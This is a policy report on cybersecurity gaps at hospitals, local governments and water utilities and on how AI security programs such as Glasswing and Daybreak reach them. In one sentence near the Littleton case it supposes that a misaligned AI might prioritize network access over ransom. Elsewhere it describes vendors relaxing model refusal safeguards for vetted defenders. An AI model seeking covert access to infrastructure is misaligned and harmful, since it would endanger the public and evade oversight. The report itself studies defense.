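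New York has its own cybersecurity regulation for hospitals. Since October 2024, hospitals there have had to report serious cyber incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the rest of the regulation took effect a year later. Each hospital must have a chief information security officer, test its defenses every year and require multi-factor login for access from outside. The officer can work for an outside company, which makes the rule easier for small hospitals to follow. The state also set aside $500 million to help health care providers upgrade their technology. Rhode Island, by contrast, has a cybersecurity strategy but no strong enforceable requirements for hospitals, according to the local news site Progressive Charlestown (2026).

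The European Union's January 2025 action plan for hospitals relies more on support than on requirements. A separate EU law, NIS2, already sets security duties for medium-sized and large health care providers. The action plan calls for a support center at the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning service for hospitals, and teams that can assist during an attack. It also suggests that governments give small hospitals vouchers to spend on security. Vouchers address small hospitals' lack of money but not their lack of influence and expertise, so the plan depends largely on the support center to make up for those.

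### Who should pay

The AHA has argued that mandates and penalties target the wrong organizations and would take money hospitals need for their own defense, as ArcaMax's *Experts* reported in 2024. It says most breaches of health data come from hacks of other organizations, including software and service companies. The Change Healthcare attack strongly supports that view. But the attack on Scripps hit a hospital system's own network, and stricter rules for suppliers might have done nothing to stop it. The AHA's position also depends on funding, as it supported the Senate bill and praised the grants in it.

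HHS estimated that its proposed HIPAA changes would cost everyone the rule covers, from insurers to small clinics, a total of about $9 billion in the first year. The federal government has offered hospitals little toward such costs. The Biden administration asked Congress for $800 million for high-need hospitals and another $500 million in incentives, but Progressive Charlestown reports that neither was in the budget that passed. The Trump administration's 2026 request had no dedicated money for hospital security, although its South Carolina pilot for rural hospitals, Project Lifeline 250, came later.

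The obvious reply to the hospitals is to combine requirements with funding. *Mandates, Money, and the End of Voluntary Hospital Cybersecurity*, published in 2026 by Brookings, a think tank, discusses this combination. The Warner and Wyden bill would pair its requirements with $1.3 billion for hospitals, according to *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance* (Muoio, 2026). Divided equally among roughly 6,000 American hospitals, that would be a little over $200,000 each, or about one year's security budget for the $30 million hospital. It could pay for multi-factor login and some replacement machines, but not for a permanent security team.

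The San Diego study strengthens the case for public money. When a hospital improves its security, it also helps shorten waits at other emergency departments in the area, but nobody pays it for that benefit. If the government required better security without funding it, each hospital would have to cover this cost alone. Voluntary funding might go to hospitals that were already interested. Even combining funding with a requirement would not solve the staffing problem quickly. Hospitals told HHS that skilled applicants prefer industries that pay better and that personnel policies often rule out remote work, so a rural hospital may have to choose from applicants who live nearby.

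Lenders and insurers could also push hospitals to spend more. Dyrda (2026) reports in *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk* that the rating agency Fitch now links cyberattacks to financial stress and to the credit ratings of vulnerable hospitals. A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive. If it added half a percentage point to the interest on $50 million of debt, the hospital would pay $250,000 more each year, which a finance director would notice. IBM estimates that a health care breach costs $6.64 million on average, a figure Diaz (2026) cites in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*, but a few enormous breaches can raise that average a lot, so it is a poor guide for a rural hospital.

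Hospitals' experience with cyber insurance suggests that this kind of pressure can backfire. Premiums rose by an average of 46 percent in 2021, and they more than doubled for five of 56 hospitals that HHS had data on. Some hospitals responded by giving up their coverage. Others had policies that excluded them for failing to meet minimum security standards, a problem that was worse for small and rural hospitals. A lower credit rating could likewise take money from the hospitals that most need to spend it on security, and hospitals that don't borrow on the bond market may not have a rating that could be lowered.

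### The reaction to Mythos

In 2026 hospital security chiefs worried about AI models that are good at hacking. One of them, Claude Mythos, is so capable that its developer, Anthropic, restricts who can use it, but others may build similar models and restrict them less. In *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, from Health-ISAC, a group through which health care organizations share information about threats, chief security officer Errol Weiss says that security chiefs expect such tools to cut the time attackers need from months or days to hours and minutes. They fear more ransomware, less warning and outages at several hospitals at once. Weiss thinks AI-assisted attacks will outpace defenders who work at human speed "unless we change how we operate."

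This forecast comes from people whose job is to anticipate attacks, and it includes no supporting data. Intruders were already quick before Mythos. They needed only 1 hour and 24 minutes to move from the first hacked machine to another, according to a figure HHS took from the security company CrowdStrike. AI may therefore save attackers more time before the break-in than after it.

Simultaneous outages deserve the most attention. In San Diego in 2021, patients could go to neighboring hospitals because the computers there still worked. If one attacker had shut down all the hospitals in the area, ambulances would have driven much farther, and the harm per patient could have been well above what McGlave or Dameff measured. The Health Management Academy has counted 65 disruptive attacks since 2022, a little more than one a month. This gives a rough baseline for checking whether Weiss is right,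 because a large increase should be visible within a year or so.

Weiss probably describes the concerns of larger hospitals better than those of small hospitals. HHS found that small hospitals were much less likely to belong to Health-ISAC, and some hospitals it interviewed complained that threat warnings were cumbersome and repetitive.

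## Local governments and water utilities

The United States has more than 90,000 local governments, about 15 for every hospital. The Census Bureau's 2022 count included about 3,000 counties and 36,000 cities, towns and townships. The rest were school districts and special districts, which usually do one job, such as running a library or a sewer system. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts the number of public water systems at 152,000, but that includes campgrounds and factories with their own wells. About 50,000 are *community water systems*, which supply homes year-round. More than nine in ten of these serve 10,000 people or fewer.

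A town of that size rarely employs anyone just for security. Its head of IT may also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson, Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that helps governments defend their networks, says in Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*. At a small water utility, the person who tests the chlorine may also look after the computers, and the contractor who installed the pump controller may be the only one who understands it.

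### What officials say about their defenses

The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, by Deloitte and the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), covers the chief information security officers of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. The share who were very or extremely confident that their state's data and systems were safe from cyberthreats fell from 48 percent (about 25 officials) in 2022 to 22 percent (about 11) in 2026.

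About 47 percent of the officials surveyed lacked confidence in their defenses against AI-enabled attacks. The share was already about 41 percent two years earlier, a difference of roughly three officials. Over the same period, the share who saw AI-enabled attacks as a major threat for the coming year fell from 71 percent to 55 percent. The survey began in October 2025, so most of the officials probably answered before they had heard of Mythos.

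No towns took part in the survey. Of the state officials who did, 63 percent had little or no confidence in local governments and public universities, up from 35 percent in 2022. But these officials probably hear mostly about the towns that get into trouble. A pessimistic answer might also help them ask for money, at a time when budgets were shrinking in 16 percent of the states.

The survey is a rare count of AI defense in use. Of 51 officials, 23 already used generative AI in their security operations, for jobs such as sorting alarms, and another 21 planned to start within a year. Nobody seems to have asked towns the same question, so we can't tell how far they lag behind their states.

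The Center for Internet Security runs a voluntary cybersecurity self-assessment every year that towns can take. Its *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025) reports that 4,151 organizations took part in the 2024 round, 3,538 of them local. The local participants make up about 4 percent of the country's local governments, and the weakest governments are probably underrepresented. Even so, StateScoop reports that 80 percent of participants in one round had fewer than five security employees.

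Each organization gets a score from 1 to 7, and CIS recommends at least 5. Roughly, a 3 means the organization has a written policy, a 5 means it is putting it into practice, and a 6 means it has tested the result. An organization can also get a 5 by formally accepting the risk of going without a protection, so the score partly reflects paperwork.

In one recent round, 22 of 48 states scored 5 or higher, according to Springbrook Software, which sells software to local governments. The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024) reports that local governments did worse than states in 2023 and that returning participants had improved by 4 percent in a year. At that pace, a town with a score of 3 would need about 13 years to reach 5.

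### One security team for thousands of towns

A town that can't hire its own security team can share one with other governments. For more than 20 years, the main way to do this was through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs and which was free for state and local governments. CIS's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* lists MS-ISAC's main services as security warnings, a 24-hour operations center, network sensors, and a tool that blocks malicious websites.

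The blocking tool suits a small town particularly well because someone in the town changes a setting once, and analysts elsewhere keep the list of known malicious sites up to date. When an employee clicks on a link in a phishing email, the computer first looks up the website's numerical address. If the town sends its lookups through MS-ISAC, the tool checks the website's name against the list and withholds the address if it finds a match, so the page never loads. Similarly, analysts who find a new attack in one county can set the sensors in every other county to look for it.

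Federal funding for MS-ISAC ran out at the end of September 2025. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) puts the cut at $10 million, or about $540 for each of the 18,574 members it had at the time. The government said that the center duplicated other federal programs and that priorities had changed, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. MS-ISAC began charging fees, and by about June 2026 it had 5,618 members, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a drop of 70 percent.

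The loss of protection was probably smaller than that. MS-ISAC still had nearly 1,100 network sensors and collected data from about 400,000 protected computers, both only slightly fewer than before. So the governments that relied on it most seem to have stayed, and many of those that left may have used little more than the emailed warnings. Kentucky left after deciding membership wasn't worth the price.

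However, a town with no other source of warnings may not receive even the emails. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local organizations lost their access. Of the remaining members, 1,592 have yearly budgets below $25 million, and CIS gives 254 of these a free or discounted membership. CIS spent about $1 million a month supporting the center in 2025 and won't say how long it will continue.

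Fifteen states have bought memberships that cover all their local governments. A town in one of these states pays nothing, but someone there still has to sign up. Texas alone bought coverage through November 2026 for more than 6,000 organizations, yet by June the fifteen states together had added only 2,895.

Some states are building their own shared services. About a fifth of the officials surveyed by NASCIO and Deloitte said their state was at least partly moving toward a "whole-of-state" approach, in which the state helps defend towns, schools and sometimes hospitals. In one such state, software automatically blocks some attacks on local networks, but analysts often need a local coordinator's approval to do anything more. "We can no longer wait for approval," said the state's security chief, who wants software to act first and people to review its actions afterward. That would make AI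 much more useful to a town when its coordinator is unavailable, provided the town is willing to let the state shut down its machines.

Money for such services has come largely from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with about $1 billion for four years. Split equally, this would be less than $3,000 a year for each local government, so it makes sense for states to buy services in bulk. One state used the program to bring security software, staff training and vulnerability management to 85 percent of its local governments. Another had trouble finding eligible applicants, and a third struggled to pay its required share of the costs. As of May 2026, Congress was still considering whether to renew the program, according to Axios. One state official said governments were slow to take the money because they doubted it would last.

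### The default password in Aliquippa

On November 25, 2023, a controller made by the Israeli company Unitronics stopped working normally at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and its screen showed an anti-Israel message. The station maintains water pressure in two nearby townships. US agencies attributed the attack to hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The break-in took very little skill because anyone on the internet could connect to the controller, which still had the Unitronics factory password, 1111. An alarm alerted the utility, whose workers turned off the automatic system and ran the pumps by hand. The water stayed safe to drink. The Star's *US tries to contain hacking campaign targeting water systems* (2023) reports that the attackers had also hit other utilities, which CISA described as a "small number".

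AI defense would have added little here, because the flaw was already known and the attackers announced themselves. Someone needed to notice that the controller was on the internet and change its four-digit password. Search engines that list internet-connected equipment had existed for over a decade, and CISA already offered utilities free scans. AI could perhaps have worked out which utility owned the controller and kept contacting it until someone replied. Changing the product was a better solution. Unitronics soon released an update that requires a new password, though a utility that hadn't changed its password might not install the update either.

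The same weakness was still common more than two years later. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states in July 2026. According to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026), many of the controllers connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall in between. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos saw the same pattern as in 2023 of small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords, which he called "very low-hanging fruit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

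This time some of the effects were physical. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions flooding and a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Attackers also changed passwords to lock operators out, and some towns told residents to boil their water, according to CISA. Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran, which the United States had been fighting since February.

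*Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a count by the think tank CSIS that lists 36 attacks in Minnesota and only nine in Michigan, the state with the next most. One possible reason for the gap is that contractors tend to set up many customers' equipment the same way. The FBI noticed such similarities among several victims and warned that they could let an attacker reuse a method that had worked. A contractor who made the same mistake at 30 utilities should also be able to fix it at all 30.

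CISA warned that even well-run utilities might have modems that a supplier had installed without the utility's knowledge. An AI tool that lists the machines on a utility's own network could miss such a modem, because its traffic travels over the mobile phone network. A scan from outside would find the modem, but might show only that it belonged to a phone company's customer.

### Ten months in Littleton

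Littleton, Massachusetts, has about 10,000 residents, according to CBS News, and a small public utility that supplies electricity and water. On a Friday in November 2023, the utility's general manager, Nick Lawler, got a call from someone who claimed to be from the FBI and wanted him to click on a link. Lawler suspected a scam, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA). On Monday, federal agents came to the office and said the utility was one of about 200 organizations that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into.

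CyberInsider reports that the intruders had been there since February, which makes at most 290 days by the time of the call. The usual figure of more than 300 days presumably includes part of the following month, when federal officials left the intruders alone to study them.

The attackers got in through a firewall with a known flaw, which a managed security provider was supposed to patch but had not finished patching. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, Lawler calls the flaw a zero-day, while MITRE's *Dark Reading* describes it as a year old. Both could be true if attackers were using the flaw before the maker learned of it and the utility's firewall then stayed unpatched.

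By Lawler's account, anyone with an administrator's password could reach the utility's whole network once inside. MITRE reported that separation between the networks protected the control equipment. But Dragos, which supplied the utility's sensors, found office and control traffic mixed on the same network, which fits Lawler's version better. Dragos also found the intruders moving around near the control equipment. According to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, they took information about that equipment but no sensitive customer data.

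Those sensors were already in place when the FBI called. CyberInsider reports that they had been there since August, though Lawler remembers only a month or two. They didn't lead to the discovery because the utility was still setting up the system, and the Dragos analysts who search customers' records for intruders had not fully started work. Once the analysts did, they found in the records where the intruders had gone. Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch with free help from CISA.

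An ordinary scanner could have detected the unpatched firewall, as long as someone other than the provider checked the results. AI might have helped more with detection. Volt Typhoon mostly uses the tools that a network already has, such as remote desktop, so there is little malicious software to find. A program that had learned the network's normal traffic might still have noticed an office account connecting to control equipment for the first time. If it had started in August, it could have caught the intruders about three months sooner, but not during the first six months, when there were no sensors. (A program that started while the intruders were already active might also have learned to treat them as normal.)

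The sensors came through an APPA program that uses federal money and has awarded more than $14 million to 32 utilities, or about $440,000 each. Equipping all of the country's roughly 2,000 public power utilities at that price would cost nearly $900 million.

The Littleton intruders don't seem to have wanted money. US officials think China was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a future conflict, and even a small utility was apparently worth ten months of effort for that purpose. A misaligned AI might also prioritize access over ransom, but one state's strategy is weak evidence of what an AI would do.

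### Rules for water utilities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water but has limited power over water utilities' computers. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, write an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have done both. About four-fifths of community water systems are too small for the law to apply.

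In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating these requirements. Some had never changed default passwords, and some used one login for all staff. The 70 percent figure doesn't measure how many systems are easy to break into, because an incomplete plan also counts as a violation and the EPA didn't choose the systems at random.

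The agency's inspector general came closer to measuring that in 2024, with an external scan of 1,062 systems that each served more than 50,000 people. The scan found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, about 9 percent. No similar scan seems to exist for the small systems.

States inspect the pumps, tanks and wells of most community water systems about every three years. In March 2023, the EPA told them to check cybersecurity on the same visits. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the order, according to SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026). The withdrawal came in October 2023, about six weeks before the attack on Aliquippa.

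The order probably wouldn't have protected Aliquippa, since inspectors could have visited only about a quarter of the systems by then. But they could have visited nearly all of them before July 2026. Inspectors who asked whether the pump controller was on the internet and what its password was might have prevented some of that summer's attacks. State inspectors are experts in water, not computers, and could easily miss a contractor's modem, which is a good reason to keep the checklist short but not to leave out these two questions.

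There is still no general federal requirement for small water utilities to secure their controllers. Willson (2026) reports in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that two Senate Democrats introduced a bill in August 2026 to set standards, and that Republicans and the industry have long opposed such standards. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) compares a bill in Congress that would give the EPA direct authority with another that would have an industry-led organization write the standards, as already happens for the electric grid.

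People who run water systems may write more practical rules than the EPA would. But the electric model's standards apply to the *bulk electric system*, mainly large power plants and long-distance lines, which doesn't include Littleton's utility. A water version would do little for the smallest systems unless Congress specifically included them, and then someone would have to pay. The American Water Works Association asked Congress for money in a letter published after the July attacks (AWWA, 2026).

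Voluntary help still falls far short of the need. The Water Watch Center, which opened in August 2026 and connects utilities with free assistance, had heard from more than 100 systems by late November (Teale, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, 2026). That is about one in 500 community water systems. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing group, has about 400 members (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026).

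### What a ransomware attack costs a government

In July 2025, ransomware hit St. Paul, Minnesota, a city of about 300,000 people. The city shut down most of its network and refused to pay the ransom. *What the St. Paul Cyberattack Means for Local Government Cybersecurity* (Sweeney, 2025) describes three weeks of disrupted services and a deployment of the National Guard. About 3,500 city employees had to reset their passwords in person.

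Ransomware hit Nevada's state government the following month. The state later reported that recovery took 28 days and cost about $1.5 million, mostly for outside specialists. It paid no ransom. The intruder had got in that May, when an employee downloaded a tampered copy of a tool for managing computers. Nevada therefore had about three months to catch the intruder before the ransomware ran, and AI that watches for unusual behavior might have helped it do so.

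The average recovery cost for state and local governments was higher, at $2.83 million in 2024, according to American City & County's *Cities and counties can take key steps to avoid costly ransomware attacks*. The figure is a mean from a survey that included 270 people from such governments, and a town with 20 computers would normally pay far less. The $10 million that MS-ISAC lost would cover about three and a half average recoveries, so if the center prevented even four average attacks a year, the cut cost the country more than it saved. An organization with 18,574 members seems likely to have prevented that many, but nobody has shown how many it did prevent.

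Larger local governments can have these problems too. England has 317 councils for about 57 million people, an average of 180,000 residents each, so even a fairly small one can usually afford IT staff. Yet WSP's *The Changing Cyber Threat Profile and Potential Impact on Local Councils* (2025), a study for the British government, discusses missing multi-factor login, vulnerable suppliers and a shortage of resources.

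Hackney, a London council with more than 250,000 residents, lost access to many of its systems in a ransomware attack in October 2020. The recovery cost more than £12 million, and some services took over a year to return. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the council had not patched all its machines and had left open an unused account whose password was the same as its username.

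English councils have one advantage over American towns. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers them a website-blocking service much like MS-ISAC's, and the national government pays for it. A council in financial trouble therefore has no membership fee to cut, but it still has to patch its own machines and close its old accounts.

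## How AI security tools reach small institutions

A free website-blocking service suits a small council because people elsewhere do the daily work. Some AI defenses arrive in the same way, while others are tools that somebody at the council, clinic or utility has to operate. There are five main routes:

| Route | What arrives | What the recipient still has to do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
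| Direct access | A strong AI model, often at a discount | Apply, give the model something to examine, check its results, make the repairs | At places with nobody to run it |
| Repair at the source | Safer versions of shared software | Install them | At products that no longer get updates |
| Automatic updates and cloud hosting | A repair that installs itself | Leave updates on, look after passwords and settings | At medical devices, controllers and many servers on site |
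| Managed security providers | Monitoring and response by an outside company | Pay, connect the machines, decide what the provider may shut down | At machines the provider can't see |
| Public and volunteer programs | Advice, free services, sometimes equipment | Sign up, and keep things going afterward | When the funding or the volunteers leave |

### Direct access to the strongest models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

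Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries joined the project in June, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people, whereas Littleton's utility serves about 10,000. A small utility might still benefit through its suppliers. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos, which supplied Littleton's sensors, has announced that it is a member.

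In May, senior security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join the projects that test what new models can do in cybersecurity, according to Axios. The same month, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked the Department of Homeland Security how it planned to coordinate preparations with state and local governments, MeriTalk reports.

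OpenAI aimed for a wider group from the start. Its *trusted access* program checks users' identities and then relaxes some of the safeguards that normally make a model refuse hacking-related requests. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes a plan for two versions of a model, a heavily safeguarded one for general use and a more permissive one for vetted defenders. An OpenAI executive said this would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that the company later committed to including hospitals, school districts and towns in the program.

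It is hard to tell how many small institutions have joined. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, the company's set of AI tools for verified defenders, by September. Its examples are cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. One organization can presumably have several workspaces, and OpenAI doesn't break the total down by organization size.

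In December 2026, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, to vetted users, but the vetting had become much easier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest, which allows authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids. The lowest, Defense Access, covers defensive work such as confirming that a flaw is real. It is open to organizations and individuals with an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. An organization has to prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses multi-factor login. From December 15, it will need a kind of multi-factor login that phishing can't defeat, such as a physical security key. A clinic that still relies on passwords alone would therefore have to upgrade its login system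 before it could get access.

So a small hospital could plausibly be using Mythos within a week, which was impossible in April. Finding something useful for the model to do there is harder. Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, examines source code that the customer owns and suggests repairs. The California Governor's Office (2026) says the state's technology department and emergency services office are using it, along with the programming tool Claude Code. A state writes a lot of its own software, but a town may have written only a few web forms and almost certainly doesn't have the code for its billing system.

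A town could ask an AI model to check its firewall settings for mistakes or sort its security alerts. It may not need the strongest model for this, since Anthropic says its generally available models can already handle alerts and known flaws. A town mainly lacks an employee with time to ask the questions and act on the answers.

Price has become a smaller obstacle. StateScoop reports that Anthropic offered state, local and tribal governments $15 million in credits in June. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to SC Media. If every recipient got the full amount, the money would cover 150 of the country's more than 90,000 local governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement with the federal government that removes a license fee of $15 per user per month and halves usage charges for governments at every level.

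OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, and hopes that defenders will use it within six months. Much of this is OpenAI's own service, so the sum is a better measure of how much AI the company is willing to provide than of how much work will get done. After the attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. The company says teams used this to check settings and develop patches while the water kept running, but it doesn't say how many utilities took part.

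One part of the plan is meant to supply skills. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) mentions a pilot in which OpenAI and MS-ISAC, the information-sharing center that lost its federal funding, train state and local staff to use the models. OpenAI describes the participants only as an initial group and has published no results.

Institutions can also lose access suddenly. In 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5. Once the government lifted the controls, the company restored access for a set of US organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A utility that had built its defenses around that model would have needed a replacement at short notice.

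### Repairs at the source

A small institution can benefit from Mythos without having access to it if its software suppliers use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The partners mostly work on their own products, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws they have fixed.

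There are better figures for open-source software, the free, publicly readable code inside many commercial products. Anthropic has been scanning such projects itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the models, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
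| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

About one in eight of the reported flaws has a fix. (The reported flaws aren't a subset of the reviewed ones, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the outside review.) The share was similar in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The November total includes less serious flaws, which maintainers may fix more slowly, so the similar shares are only weak evidence that the backlog isn't shrinking.

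In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, some fixes appear without announcement, and many maintainers are volunteers who were already overloaded. A few asked Anthropic to slow down. The same shortage of people affects the stage before reporting. Outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through that channel. That leaves up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that maintainers may not know about, although some turned out to be duplicates of known problems.

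Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. They didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer to accept the changes, and they could pay someone to do the work. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The credits should help with writing and testing patches, but less with the time volunteers need to review them.

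Outsiders have found it hard to check Anthropic's figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but called the data "fishy" because so few flaws had patches and Anthropic had released so little detail. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws, but its list of individual findings showed only 202. Anthropic had updated the list just twice, which may explain part of the difference.

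Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Claude overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. The ratings are supposed to help a small organization decide what to fix first, but they are of little use for that if nine flaws in ten are rated urgent.

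Fixing flaws looked easier in an earlier test, the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with ARPA-H. The competing systems found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 61 percent. But the organizers could test each patch immediately. In a real project, a maintainer also has to decide whether the change might break something for users, fit it in with other work and publish a new version. The contest measured how well AI writes patches, and writing them was already a small part of the delay.

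Google has run similar efforts. Its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, according to Popa and Flynn. In 2025 the company also said that Big Sleep, its agent for finding flaws, had found one in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and browsers. Attackers knew about the flaw and were preparing to use it, Google said, but SQLite's developers fixed it before they could. This outcome is ideal for a small institution because its staff don't need to know about the attack.

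Fixing a flaw in the original software can protect everyone who uses it, including people who don't know they do. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes some in open62541, which carries messages between industrial machines, and DHIS2, which health ministries use to collect data. Another flaw was in wolfSSL, encryption software that runs on billions of devices. That flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine. The wolfSSL project has released a patch, but a pump controller with an old copy will get it only if the controller's maker issues an update and somebody installs it.

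Of every 1,000 flaws that Anthropic reports, about 124 have a fix so far. In Verizon's data, organizations had closed about 65 percent of vulnerability instances after 28 days. As a rough estimate, a typical machine that had all 1,000 flaws would be rid of about 80 of them four weeks after the fixes came out. That number is probably too high, because Verizon's figure covers only flaws that attackers were already using. However, maintainers will release more fixes with time, and machines that update themselves should do much better.

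### Automatic updates and cloud hosting

Automatic updates remove most of the steps between releasing a patch and installing it. When Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws, a clinic's copies of Firefox could download the new version and switch to it the next time someone restarted the browser, without the clinic needing to know what the flaws were. Windows can install most of its monthly fixes the same way, although staff can postpone them, and someone has to replace the computer when Microsoft stops supporting its version of Windows.

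This route covers a large share of the ordinary office equipment in small institutions. It works badly for medical devices and controllers, for the same reasons they are hard to patch by hand. Many servers could update automatically, but the owner may have turned that off after an update broke the billing program.

Automatic updates also let one supplier break many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and many machines stayed down until someone went to each one and removed a file by hand. A clinic with a part-time IT employee could have waited days for that repair. Suppliers can reduce the risk by updating a small share of customers first, which gives small institutions some of the benefit of delaying updates without having to plan the delay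 themselves.

With *cloud hosting*, the supplier runs the software on its own machines and installs the patches, and customers use it over the internet. This made a difference in March 2021, when attackers were using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, the Microsoft email software that organizations run themselves. Their victims included many small businesses and local governments. The flaws didn't affect Exchange Online, the hosted version, so a town that had already moved its email there had nothing to install.

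The customer still has to manage accounts. Microsoft won't know that a town clerk has left and that the clerk's account should be closed, and a criminal with a stolen password can log in even if the service is fully patched. Moving to a cloud service also takes work and money at the start, and some small institutions have slow or unreliable internet connections. A utility shouldn't rely on a cloud service as the only way to control its pumps, because a storm could cut the connection.

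Hosting also lets one break-in affect many institutions at once, as happened in two attacks that customers could not have stopped by patching. In May 2026, attackers used a flaw in Canvas, a program that schools use for coursework, to steal names, email addresses and private messages. The attack disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 schools and universities, according to *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026). In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read Exchange Online email at about two dozen organizations, including the US State Department.

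Hosting is still probably the safer choice for a typical town's email and websites. In the October PHP emergency, the fix arrived sooner where a hosting company managed the site, although customers who pay for managed hosting may also be more careful in other ways.

### Managed security providers

A managed security provider can watch a small institution's on-site machines. It puts sensors on them, has analysts on duty at night and may install patches. AI should help such a company a great deal, because if AI sorts most of the alarms, each analyst can look after more clients, and the price for each client might fall.

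AI companies have chosen other companies' security products and services as one of their main ways to reach small organizations. Partners have announced more than 35 products and services that use OpenAI's Daybreak models, and Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into tools that their customers already run. The customer sees a list of suggested patches or an alarm and can't ask the model for anything else, so an untrained user can benefit from a model that could also write exploits. Providers whose staff use Claude to do security work for clients need separate approval, and the clients receive only work that the staff have reviewed.

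The client has less to do but still has to make the decisions that are hardest to hand over. Someone at a clinic has to tell the provider which machines exist, which ones it may disconnect, and whom to call before disconnecting the one that holds patient records. If the provider needs permission and that contact is asleep, a fast AI alarm saves very little time. DSIT's survey found that many very small businesses in Britain already have an outside provider, so this route reaches many organizations that will never apply for access to a frontier model. It reaches few of those below the security poverty line unless someone else pays for the provider.

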